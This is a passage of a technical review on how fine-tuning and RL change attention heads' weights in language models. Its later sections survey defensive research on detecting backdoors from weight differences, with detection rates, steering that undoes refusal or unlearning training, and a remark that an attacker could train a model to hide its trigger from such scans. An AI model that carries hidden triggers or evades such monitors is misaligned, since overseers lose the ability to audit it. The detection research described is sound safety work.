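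where $\sigma(W)$ is the list of all the singular values of $W$. After RL, the subspaces had rotated only slightly and the singular values were almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The comparison included a supervised and an RL version of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar performance in mathematics, so better learning of the task doesn't explain the difference. Models trained with DPO, and others trained by RL to use tools, showed the same small rotations.

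A small update $\Delta W$ in any direction barely changes a matrix's singular values, because none of them can change by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. Showing that RL avoids the strongest directions would therefore require comparing its updates with random updates of the same size.

To see which weights RL changes, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values and their vectors, and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. RL changed these less often than chance would predict, and it changed small weights more often. Rounding could produce some of this pattern, because large weights need larger updates before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't account for everything, because their optimiser works in 32 bits. But rounding can still affect which changes are visible in the stored weights.

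Another experiment restricted which weights RL could update. When RL could update only the most principal half of the weights, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse. Training closely followed ordinary RL when updates were limited to the roughly 70% of weights that were small or not principal. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, although rounding may also have slowed the principal-only run.

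A related test used PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from a matrix's strongest singular directions. Under RL, PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed sooner. These results fit the claim that pushing RL along the strongest directions is harmful, but they don't show which directions ordinary RL uses, because PiSSA also changes the size of the early updates.

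### A rotation that leaves the heads unchanged

RL runs that start from the same model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data and with different algorithms. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights that changed in both, divided by the number that changed in either. In the 13th layer, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for the query, key, value and output matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Rounding may explain some of the excess, since the runs start with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change.

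The changed weights formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and columns of the output matrix. These rows and columns correspond to the heads' internal coordinates. Those coordinates are arbitrary for values and outputs, so a stripe in the value matrix doesn't identify a direction the head reads from the residual stream.

Zhu and colleagues tested how rotating these coordinates affects the pattern. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base with RL, they rotated the value and output weights in one layer, and in another they also changed the order of the heads. Neither edit changes what the model computes. The pattern's overlap with that of an unedited run fell to chance in both edited layers but stayed high in the others. They call this causal evidence that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers RL.

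The result does show that the positions of the changed weights depend on the coordinates. But after a rotation, the same row and column no longer refer to the same thing, so the overlap could collapse even if training made identical changes to every OV matrix. Under plain gradient descent, that is exactly what would happen. If $R$ is the rotation and $G$ is the gradient for the OV matrix, the rotated factors are $W_O R^T$ and $R W_V$, and their gradients are

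$$G\,W_V^T R^T \quad\text{and}\quad R\,W_O^T G .$$

In the rotated run, the gradients of $W_O$ and $W_V$ are the old gradients with the same rotation applied, so under plain gradient descent the rotations cancel in the product $W_{OV}$ at every step. They may not cancel under Adam, which rescales each entry separately. Comparing $\Delta W_{OV}$ between the rotated and unrotated runs would show whether RL learned something different or just stored the same change in different coordinates.

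The results on singular values don't depend on this choice, because rotating a head's value weights leaves the layer's singular values and read directions unchanged. However, these describe all the heads together rather than each head separately.

### Which findings carry over to single heads

A small change to a head's factors guarantees a small change to its OV matrix. With $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ for the largest singular value,

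$$\lVert \Delta W_{OV} \rVert_F \le \lVert W_O \rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta W_V \rVert_F + \lVert \Delta W_O \rVert_F\, \lVert W_V + \Delta W_V \rVert_2 .$$

The QK matrix has the same kind of bound. The bound must use the factors of a single head, because a small relative change to a layer can be a larger relative change to one of its heads. If a value matrix covers 32 heads of equal norm and changes by 2%, the whole change could be in one head, whose value weights would then have changed by about 11%.

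Growth in a layer's largest singular values carries over only partly to its heads' OV and QK matrices. The squared length of $W_V v$ is the sum of the squared lengths of $W_V^h v$ over the heads. So if a value matrix in Llama 3 8B responds more strongly to some direction $v$ after fine-tuning, at least one head's value matrix must also respond more strongly. That head's OV matrix may not, if its output weights shrank or if they barely use the internal coordinates in which the response grew. Si and colleagues didn't examine output matrices. A stronger query affects the QK matrix only where the head's keys use the same internal coordinates.

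An intruder dimension in an output matrix has a direct meaning for the heads. If the new output matrix contains a piece $\sigma u v^T$, and $v_h$ is the part of $v$ that belongs to head $h$, the piece contributes

$$\sigma\, u\, \big(v_h^T\, W_V^h\big)$$

to that head's new OV matrix. Every head that uses the piece writes along the same direction $u$, but the amount depends on $v_h$ and on the head's values. If $v$ is spread evenly over 32 heads, each $v_h$ has a length of only about 0.18, so the strongest piece in the layer may be a weak one in every head. The counts in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* combine all the weight matrices in a model, so they don't show how many intruders are in attention or how strong they are in any OV or QK matrix.

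A sparse change to a head's weights can produce a dense change in its OV and QK matrices. Changing the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ of the value matrix by $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon$ times column $a$ of $W_O$ to column $b$ of the OV matrix, so one changed weight can alter thousands of entries. If RL changed a random 5% of the weights in the value matrix of a head of width 128, about 99.9% of the matrix's columns would contain at least one changed weight, and almost every entry of the OV matrix would change. The same calculation holds for queries and keys.

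The rank of an update carries over better from whole matrices to single heads. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates to whole matrices had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. If an update with 4,096 rows is 20 short of full rank, the 128 rows belonging to any one head are at most 20 short. The term $W_O\,\Delta W_V$ in that head's OV change then has a rank of at least 108 if $W_O$ has full rank, although changes to the output matrix could cancel some of it.

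A high rank doesn't mean that the change is spread evenly over many directions. Rounding alone can raise the rank, as in

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.3&0.6\\0.6&1.2\end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

where rounding to whole numbers turns a matrix of rank one into a matrix of rank two. An RL update could have nearly full rank in every head and still have most of its effect along a few directions. To find out, one would need the singular values of $\Delta W_{OV}$ and $\Delta W_{QK}$, weighted by the inputs that each head receives.

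## Whether fine-tuning gives a head a new function

When fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, the heads involved may be doing the same job more strongly, or training may have built a new circuit (a set of components that work together on the task). Experiments on entity tracking favour the first explanation, and experiments on arithmetic favour the second. Most of this evidence concerns heads' outputs, attention patterns or importance, not their OV and QK matrices. The first three can change just because a head's inputs did.

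### The same circuit in four models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied prompts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes and then ask what one box contains. Guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Arithmetic training improved performance on the box task.

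To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they replaced what one component passes to another with its value from a scrambled prompt, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct object. After pruning, 72 heads remained in four groups, counting a head once for each group it belongs to:

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Earlier mention of the box's label | Collect information from that part of the text |
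| Position detectors | 20 | Label in the question | Find the position of the box's object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | Attend to the object and copy it |

The position reaches the value fetchers through their queries, so this last step is Q-composition. The model finds the object by its place in the list, and the value fetchers then read the object's name from its token.

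Prakash and colleagues then ran exactly these heads in all four models, replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving the MLPs in place:

| Model | Full model accuracy | Accuracy with Llama's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 0.01. The groups also kept their roles. When the researchers moved head outputs between specially designed prompts, the value fetchers carried the object and the two position groups carried its position in every model. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the only evidence for it is their attention patterns.

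This is strong evidence that the old circuit survives fine-tuning, but that circuit accounts for only seven of the 16 percentage points that Goat gained over Llama. A new search in Goat and in FLoat found 175 heads in each, including 54 of the original 72 in the same groups. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components that do the same jobs as the original ones.

Those extra heads may not be new to the task. The search method sets no threshold for how many heads to include, and the researchers began with 90 candidates in Llama but 200 in Goat and FLoat, so part of the difference in circuit size was their choice. They also ran Goat's larger circuit inside the unmodified Llama, where it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both the full model and Llama's own smaller circuit. With FLoat's circuit, Llama scored 0.69. The researchers suggest that part of the gain over the full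 model may come from removing heads that work against the right answer. But Llama's own circuit also left those heads out, so at least some of the extra heads seem to have been useful before fine-tuning.

### Patching one model's outputs into another

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with the fine-tuned model's. They call this cross-model activation patching. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially. Llama could use the patched vectors, so the two models must still use similar directions in the residual stream.

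The value-fetcher result is weak evidence about the value fetchers' own weights. These heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs in Goat already include any improvement in the earlier groups. Patching in those outputs restores full accuracy, but it is close to copying in the answer.

The position transmitters are more informative. When Llama received the transmitters' outputs from Goat or FLoat, its own value fetchers presumably picked out the right object more often, even though their OV and QK matrices were unchanged. So at least part of the improvement seems to come from a change in what the value fetchers receive. The experiment doesn't show whether the transmitters improved because of changes to their OV matrices, their QK matrices or their inputs.

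In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of patching identifies a single head for a different task. The prompt is an instruction to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", and the answer already begins with "The". In the base model, the logit for repeating "quick" is 1.02 higher than the logit for "swift", while in the instruction-tuned model "swift" is 7.37 higher. Patching the instruction-tuned output of head 31 in layer 30 (L30H31) into the base model moves this difference about a fifth of the way to the instruction-tuned model's value, a score of 0.2. The next best head scores 0.06.

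L30H31 lowers the logit of "quick" in both models, so its old function has grown stronger. Its direct contribution to the logit difference rises from 2.13 to 5.7, and its attention from "The" to "quick" rises from 0.37 to 0.85. If only the attention had changed, the contribution should have risen roughly in proportion, to about 4.9. Most of the increase could therefore come from the change in attention, and the small remainder from the OV matrix and everything else. This estimate leaves out normalisation and the other tokens, and it can't distinguish a new QK matrix from new inputs to the old one. The figures also cover only one sentence pattern.

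Replacing only a head's value vectors, while keeping the base model's attention, comes closer to separating the OV side from the QK side. For heads 20 to 23 in layer 13, this scored about 0.1, higher than replacing their whole outputs. These four heads share one value head, so replacing its vectors may change all four at once, while an output patch changes only one. That alone could produce the higher score. Another possible explanation is that the base model's attention patterns suit the task better than the fine-tuned ones.

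### Connections that change more than components

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies use general training data or tasks the original model already does well. In those cases, fine-tuning is likely to strengthen an existing circuit. They chose five arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B initially does poorly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, rank-32 LoRA raised the model's accuracy from 18.3% to 80.5%.

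They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections between them. Each edge gets the score

$$\left|\,(e_{corr} - e_{clean})^T\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\,\right| ,$$

where $e_{clean}$ is the activation on the original prompt and $e_{corr}$ is the activation on an altered one, for instance with a minus sign in place of a plus. The second factor averages the gradient of the loss over $m = 5$ steps between the two. An edge scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts in a way that affects the loss. The top 5% of edges form the circuit, which reproduced more than 70% of the model's behaviour on every task, before and after training.

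Wang and colleagues counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, as a share of the number in the initial circuit. On three tasks for which they give the ratio, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, with two other parameter-efficient methods, and in models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The added nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the edge changes were mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

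The result of this comparison depends partly on how such circuits are built. A component normally stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and ten are replaced by ten others, half its edges have changed but the head still counts as unchanged. Edges near the 5% cutoff can also enter or leave after a tiny change in score. And because the original model usually gets these problems wrong, its circuit partly reflects how it produces wrong answers, so some differences would appear even if training reused every useful part.

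A new edge doesn't show which matrix changed either. Its score can rise because the sending head attends to different positions or its OV matrix changed, or because the receiving head's matrices changed. It can also rise because a later component started to use the receiving head's output, which changes the gradient. Scoring a head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges would narrow down the cause.

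Wang and colleagues tested whether the edge changes are useful in a method they call CircuitLoRA. It compares the circuits before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, picks the five layers whose edges changed most, and trains again from the original model with more LoRA rank in those layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Trained parameters | Add/subtract to 300 | Multiply/divide | Sequences | Least common multiple | Linear functions |
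|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 everywhere | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.25 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Rank 32 in five random layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| CircuitLoRA, rank 32 in five chosen layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

The random-layer version is a good control, and the gap of 10.5 points on sequences is large. However, CircuitLoRA used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers on most tasks, twice the usual rate for sequences, and the paper lists no separate learning rates for the random-layer version. If that version used the ordinary rate throughout, part of the gap is due to the learning rate rather than the choice of layers. Even if the choice of layers explains the whole gap, the result only locates useful changes in whole layers, including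 their MLPs, and doesn't show that any head took on a new function.

Another of their experiments suggests that a task new to the model can heavily reuse connections that serve other tasks. Problems such as $(61 - 45) \times 45$ combine two of the simpler tasks, addition/subtraction and multiplication/division, and the original model solved only 0.9% of them. The merged circuits for the two simpler tasks shared 69 of their 100 strongest edges with the circuit for the combined task, while the two simpler circuits shared only 51 with each other.

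Post-training for reasoning may also create new circuits. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defines emergent heads as those in the post-trained model's circuit but not the base model's, and tests them by setting their outputs to zero in the post-trained model. A drop in performance would show that the model now relies on these heads, but not that their function is new. Goat's extra heads were also missing from Llama's circuit, yet they seemed to help when they ran in Llama. A useful comparison would be to zero the same heads in the base model on easier problems that it can already solve.

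### Attention shifts in a retrieval model

RankLLaMA scores how relevant a document is to a search query. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 7B, applying LoRA to the attention matrices and MLPs of every layer. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) measured how each of the model's 1,024 heads distributes attention before and after this fine-tuning. They used 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant documents, and excluded attention to the first token, which often receives a large share regardless of the text.

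| Attention to | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Another occurrence of the same word | Generally fell from layer 11 onward, but rose in the last layer |
| Rare words | Rose in layers 8–19 and fell in layers 20–32 |
| Query words, from document words | Rose in layers 8–22 |

The drop in exact matching is surprising for a search model. But a token also counts as a match for itself, so the measure mixes attention between the query and the document with attention from a token to itself. Perlman and colleagues suspect that self-attention explains the rise in the last layer. "Rare" is also a loose term, because the threshold excludes only about the 180 most frequent words. The middle layers may simply attend more to content words and less to words such as "the". Heads within a layer also varied widely on this measure.

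To find out which attention updates matter, the researchers restored the original attention weights in some heads or layers and kept the fine-tuned MLPs throughout. Performance dropped most when they restored layers 10–18, and layer 29 was also important. In the opposite test, they kept the attention updates only in a window of six layers. Windows within layers 10–18 gained more than 0.4 on a standard ranking score, out of a total gain of 0.71 from fine-tuning. But the baseline was the original model, without the fine-tuned MLPs, so the 0.4 includes whatever the MLPs contribute. Keeping the attention updates in a single layer gave roughly the same gain for every layer except 14 and 29, as one would expect if much of the gain came from the MLPs.

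The windows that mattered most were also those in which attention to rare words had risen most, with rank correlations of 0.92 when keeping the updates and −0.89 when removing them. This is weaker evidence than correlations that high would normally be. A 32-layer model has 27 windows of six layers, but neighbouring windows share five layers, and only five windows fit without overlapping. Any two quantities that both peak in the middle of the network would correlate strongly. Perlman and colleagues themselves call their account correlational.

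A change in a head's attention shows that its QK matrix or its inputs changed, but not which. Restoring the head's original weights shows that its own update matters, but not which matrix is responsible, because the query, key, value and output matrices are restored together. A large shift in attention also need not affect the answer, so *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention shifts and causal importance separately. It measures each head's shift as the KL divergence between its attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, and identifies the causally important components by another method.

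### Edits that leave the old answer in a head

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in a model by altering a small part of its weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao et al., 2025) shows that edited models often return to the old fact when the prompt begins with text about it. Llama 3 8B Instruct, edited with a method called AlphaEdit, preferred the new answer on every editing prompt, but it gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first. This rate is for a selected set of prompts, each of which had already caused a model edited with one of three other methods to return to the old answer.

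Xie and colleagues traced the problem partly to a few heads in late layers. They projected each head's output into the vocabulary and removed the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, another editing method, removing them lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new one's from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the old answer was still more likely.

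They then looked for the responsible directions with an SVD of each head's output matrix $W_O$, which differs from the SVD of the OV matrix used elsewhere. The two sets of write directions span the same space if $W_V$ has full rank, but the individual directions can differ, and each $W_O$ direction responds to the head's internal value vector instead of the residual stream. They selected the directions whose removal most reduced the old answer's probability in the head's output. In one last-layer head, the top 10% of directions, about 13 of 128, placed the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 73.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the new answer. Removing the top 10% from the relevant heads while the model ran lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%. Some drop was likely, because the selection favours directions that promote the old answer, and they did not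 compare it with the effect of removing equally active directions chosen another way.

ROME and a related method, MEMIT, change only MLP weights. In these experiments, each head therefore has the same OV and QK matrices before and after the edit, so any change in its behaviour comes from its inputs. The heads kept their old function, and the right prompt made them perform it again.

That function may be less specific than storing the old fact. All three kinds of prompt in the study mention the old answer, by repeating it, asking about it by name or summarising an article on it. A late head that copies names from the prompt would write the old answer in each case, without retrieving any stored knowledge. Showing that the head does retrieve the old fact would require a prompt that elicits the old answer without mentioning it.

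The study's second experiment comes closer to this. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget certain topics, then searched for strings that made it answer anyway. On 50 such prompts, removing the top 10% of directions from the active heads lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. These strings needn't contain the answer, so copying is a less obvious explanation. But unlike an MLP edit, this training may also have changed the heads.

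### Swapping one matrix at a time

None of these experiments separates a head's OV matrix, its QK matrix and its inputs. A direct test would take the base model and replace one of the three at a time with its fine-tuned version:

| Replaced in the base model | How |
|---|---|
| OV matrix | Use the fine-tuned $W_V$ and $W_O$ for this head |
| QK matrix | Use the fine-tuned $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for this head |
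| Inputs | Record the vectors that reach the head in the fine-tuned model, and give them to the base head |

When swapping a head's weights between the original and fine-tuned models, $W_Q$ should move with $W_K$, and $W_V$ with $W_O$, because the product of a fine-tuned $W_O$ and an original $W_V$ is a matrix that neither model uses. If fine-tuning changed the normalisation scale, the scale has to move with the weights that use it. In a model with grouped-query attention, the head also needs its own copy of the key or value weights it shares with other heads.

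The separate effects of changing the QK and OV matrices generally won't add up to the effect of changing both. Suppose the base head gives the important token a weight of 0.2 and would raise the right answer's logit by 1 if it gave that token all its attention. Fine-tuning increases these figures to 0.8 and 2, so the head's contribution grows from 0.2 to 1.6. With only the new QK matrix it would be 0.8, and with only the new OV matrix 0.4. These separate gains of 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 0.8, and the other 0.6 of the total gain appears only when both matrices change. It is therefore best to report every combination, including those that restore one original matrix in the fine-tuned model.

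Research on training from scratch has used parts of this test. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes a Pythia checkpoint from before a capability appeared and gives one head at a time the attention pattern from a later checkpoint, while keeping its earlier values. This isolates the effect of where the head attends, but a new pattern can come from new inputs as well as from a new QK matrix. Many of the heads with the largest effects had just begun to attend to the first token, and the researchers identified these heads by checking whether attention to that token had risen from every position. A QK swap in a fine-tuned model would need the same check.

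*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) swaps weights between stages of training in a model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix. The loss stays high for a long time and then suddenly falls. Putting the query, key and value weights from after the fall into the model from before it made almost no difference. The earlier model was only copying its input, and forcing its heads to attend evenly to everything hardly affected it either. A swap can therefore fail because the rest of the base model can't yet use the head's output. Restoring the original matrix in the fine-tuned model would reveal such a case, because the other components there can already use that output.

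A successful swap still leaves open whether the head does something new or only more of the same. To find out, one can build an intermediate OV matrix that keeps the original read and write directions and takes only their strengths from the fine-tuned matrix $W'_{OV}$:

$$\tilde{W}_{OV} = \sum_k (u_k^T\, W'_{OV}\, v_k)\; u_k v_k^T .$$

If this matrix gives the same improvement as $W'_{OV}$, fine-tuning has mostly reweighted what the head could already do. A strength that changes sign is an exception, since the head then does the opposite of what it did. If the improvement disappears, it depends on new directions or new pairings of old ones, as it did for the relation head in the contextual-recall model. Where several original strengths are nearly equal, the intermediate matrix should allow any mixture of their directions, because the individual directions are arbitrary. The same construction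 works for the QK matrix, apart from the complications from rotary position embeddings.

Swapping one head at a time may change the output too little to measure. In RankLLaMA, restoring a single head often left the ranking unchanged, so Perlman and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. Swapping groups of heads would have clearer effects and leave less room for backup heads to compensate. This would take little compute, since all their experiments together took about 25 hours on one GPU, including those that restored or kept each of the 1,024 heads separately.

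## Inferring what a model was trained to do from its weight change

People often publish a fine-tuned model without the fine-tuning data. If the original model is also public, anyone can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones and look for what training added, but they won't know which task to test. The added behaviour may even be a backdoor, a response that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, which a tester would have to guess.

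### Turning a weight change into a monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, propose the following procedure:

1. In each layer, subtract the original attention output matrix from the fine-tuned one, and do the same for the last matrix of the MLP. These two matrices write directly to the residual stream.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 write directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer.
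3. Run the fine-tuned model on many ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual-stream vector of any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01.

The gradient of such a matrix, like the OV gradient, is a sum of rank-one matrices whose output directions are error signals. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that any number of steps on a single input would give a change of rank one. If many training examples share a behaviour, their rank-one matrices should point in similar directions and add up to a large singular value, so the strongest directions might reveal what training added.

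Zhong and Raghunathan chose 20 by experiment. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. They skip the last three layers for numerical stability and keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.

Setting the ranges requires no examples of the hidden behaviour. If conversations are independent, the chance that the $n$th one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given range is at most $2/n$, so with $t$ ranges the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. In a 32-layer model, the method monitors 1,160 directions with two ranges each. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 10%, but the measured rates were mostly below 1%, presumably because one unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

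One weakness of this design is that anything that writes along $u_k$ raises the cosine similarity, including parts of the model that training didn't change. Projecting a matrix's input onto the read direction $v_k$ would show more directly whether the changed piece is active.

### Backdoors and forgotten topics

The backdoors in these tests make a model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, and tried to detect questions about that subject.

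| What training added | Flagged by the end of the reply (%) | Ordinary conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four models | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Backdoor, LoRA, any of three triggers | 66.7 | 0.24 |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, one trigger or two together | 100 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.3 | 0.60 |
| Backdoor, RL with poisoned ratings, five models | 99.8 | 0.70 |
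| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91.0 | 1.79 |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| Suppressing harmful content ("circuit breaker") | 95.4 | 0.90 |

On the five RL models, a method that doesn't use the weights detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. Measuring only how far the activations had moved from the original model's also worked poorly, because harmful prompts without the trigger also produced large shifts. Measuring the shift along separate directions can distinguish the effect of the trigger from that of harmful content.

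The 66.7% result is an exception to the paper's claim of at least 93% in every setting. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so already lie within the recorded ranges. But common triggers can't be the whole explanation, because the method still flagged only 69.7% of replies when they trained a similar model with three rare triggers.

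In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors took roughly 250 training steps to work properly, but with a single trigger the method also flagged every triggered prompt earlier, at step 100. A flag therefore seems to mean that the prompt resembles something in the training data, not necessarily that the model will misbehave.

Steering gives better evidence that the directions affect behaviour. When a token triggers a flag, steering removes the flagged direction from the token's activation, replacing $x$ with $x - (u_k \cdot x)\,u_k$. In the circuit-breaker model, this raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 82% when the reply began with a compliant opening. In the model that had forgotten hazardous knowledge, it restored 77% of the lost biology score and 39% of the lost hacking score, using ranges tight enough to flag 8.5% of ordinary conversations. At the original setting,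 it restored only 26% of the lost biology score. Steering did not correct the Harry Potter model, which still named the wrong author.

### Searching publicly released models

For an ordinary released model there is no known behaviour to detect, so Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions to search for one. They ran the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million conversations. For each direction, they sampled ten of the conversations with the highest similarity and ten of those with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then described what each set of ten had in common, in at most ten words. The table gives the percentage of directions whose descriptions contained a keyword:

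| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Math or formula | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Emoji | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Translation | 3.6 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The emoji result correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji more often than OLMo or Llama. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method did not predict the difference between OLMo and Llama. The test also compared the three fine-tuned models with each other and not with their base models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused Qwen's frequent emoji use.

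OLMo's training data are public, which allowed a more direct check. It showed that the number of directions about a topic is a bad estimate of how much training data the topic had. In a sample of the fine-tuning examples, about 0.1% concerned Midjourney and 2–4% concerned politics, yet three directions reflected Midjourney and none reflected politics. Mathematics made up 5–8% of the examples but only 1.5% of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may not have changed the model much, since OLMo remained poor at mathematics.

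The descriptions also can't mention a trigger that never appears in the conversations. Because all three models were given the same conversations, a topic that stands out in those conversations could also stand out in every model, whatever its training data. Qwen had six directions about politics and the other two models had none, but even if this difference is real, it doesn't show that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes about similar evidence of censorship that comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can't show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

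### What splitting by head would add

*Watch the Weights* decomposes the change in a whole attention layer's output matrix. LoRA is often applied only to queries and values, which leaves that matrix unchanged. The change in a head's OV matrix is then $W_O\,\Delta W_V$, which isn't zero, and its SVD gives the directions along which the head writes what it has newly learned to read.

The change in a head's OV matrix also has read directions in the residual stream, so we can ask which features of the attended token activate each piece of that change, whereas the read directions of the output matrix's change are in the heads' internal coordinates, which are arbitrary.

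Finally, a change that is strong for one head may be too weak to appear in a list for the whole layer. Suppose 20 directions spread over many heads each have a strength of 2, while one head gains a single new direction of strength 1. A whole-layer list of 20 contains only the shared directions, but the new direction comes first in that head's own list if the shared changes are weak there. However, keeping 20 directions for each of 32 heads gives 640 attention directions per layer instead of 20, and raises the attention part of the false-positive bound 32-fold. Keeping the strongest one or two per head would be more practical.

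### Comparing with harmless fine-tunes

Instead of finding conversations that activate a direction, one can translate the direction into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for directions obtained as in *Watch the Weights*. Multiplying a write direction $u$ by the unembedding assumes that later layers leave it unchanged. They therefore also used

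$$W_U\, J_\ell\, u ,$$

leaving out normalisation, where $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final residual-stream vector on average. With a refined estimate of $J_\ell$, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, all based on the model Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would see lists of tokens from every layer without knowing which ones mattered.

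For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, the method ranked refusal words highly. In the other, a version that reads changes to the matrices' inputs ranked the trigger highly, but ranked it just as highly in the control model, which had no backdoor.

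*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much a raw weight change can depend on the original model. Khilar ranked every token by how strongly it activated the changes in early layers. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. To correct for this, Khilar measured how many standard deviations each token's score was above its average in a handful of harmless fine-tunes. The top token was then part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

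Scanning weights can reveal the correct trigger even if those weights don't carry out the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the ranking method could also train the model to hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

### Forcing the change to be simple

Another approach is to limit the change during training so that there is less to interpret. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They added a rank-1 LoRA to all four attention matrices and all three MLP matrices in each of the 64 layers, and compared the result with full fine-tuning:

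| Test | Original (%) | Rank-1 LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Share of gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

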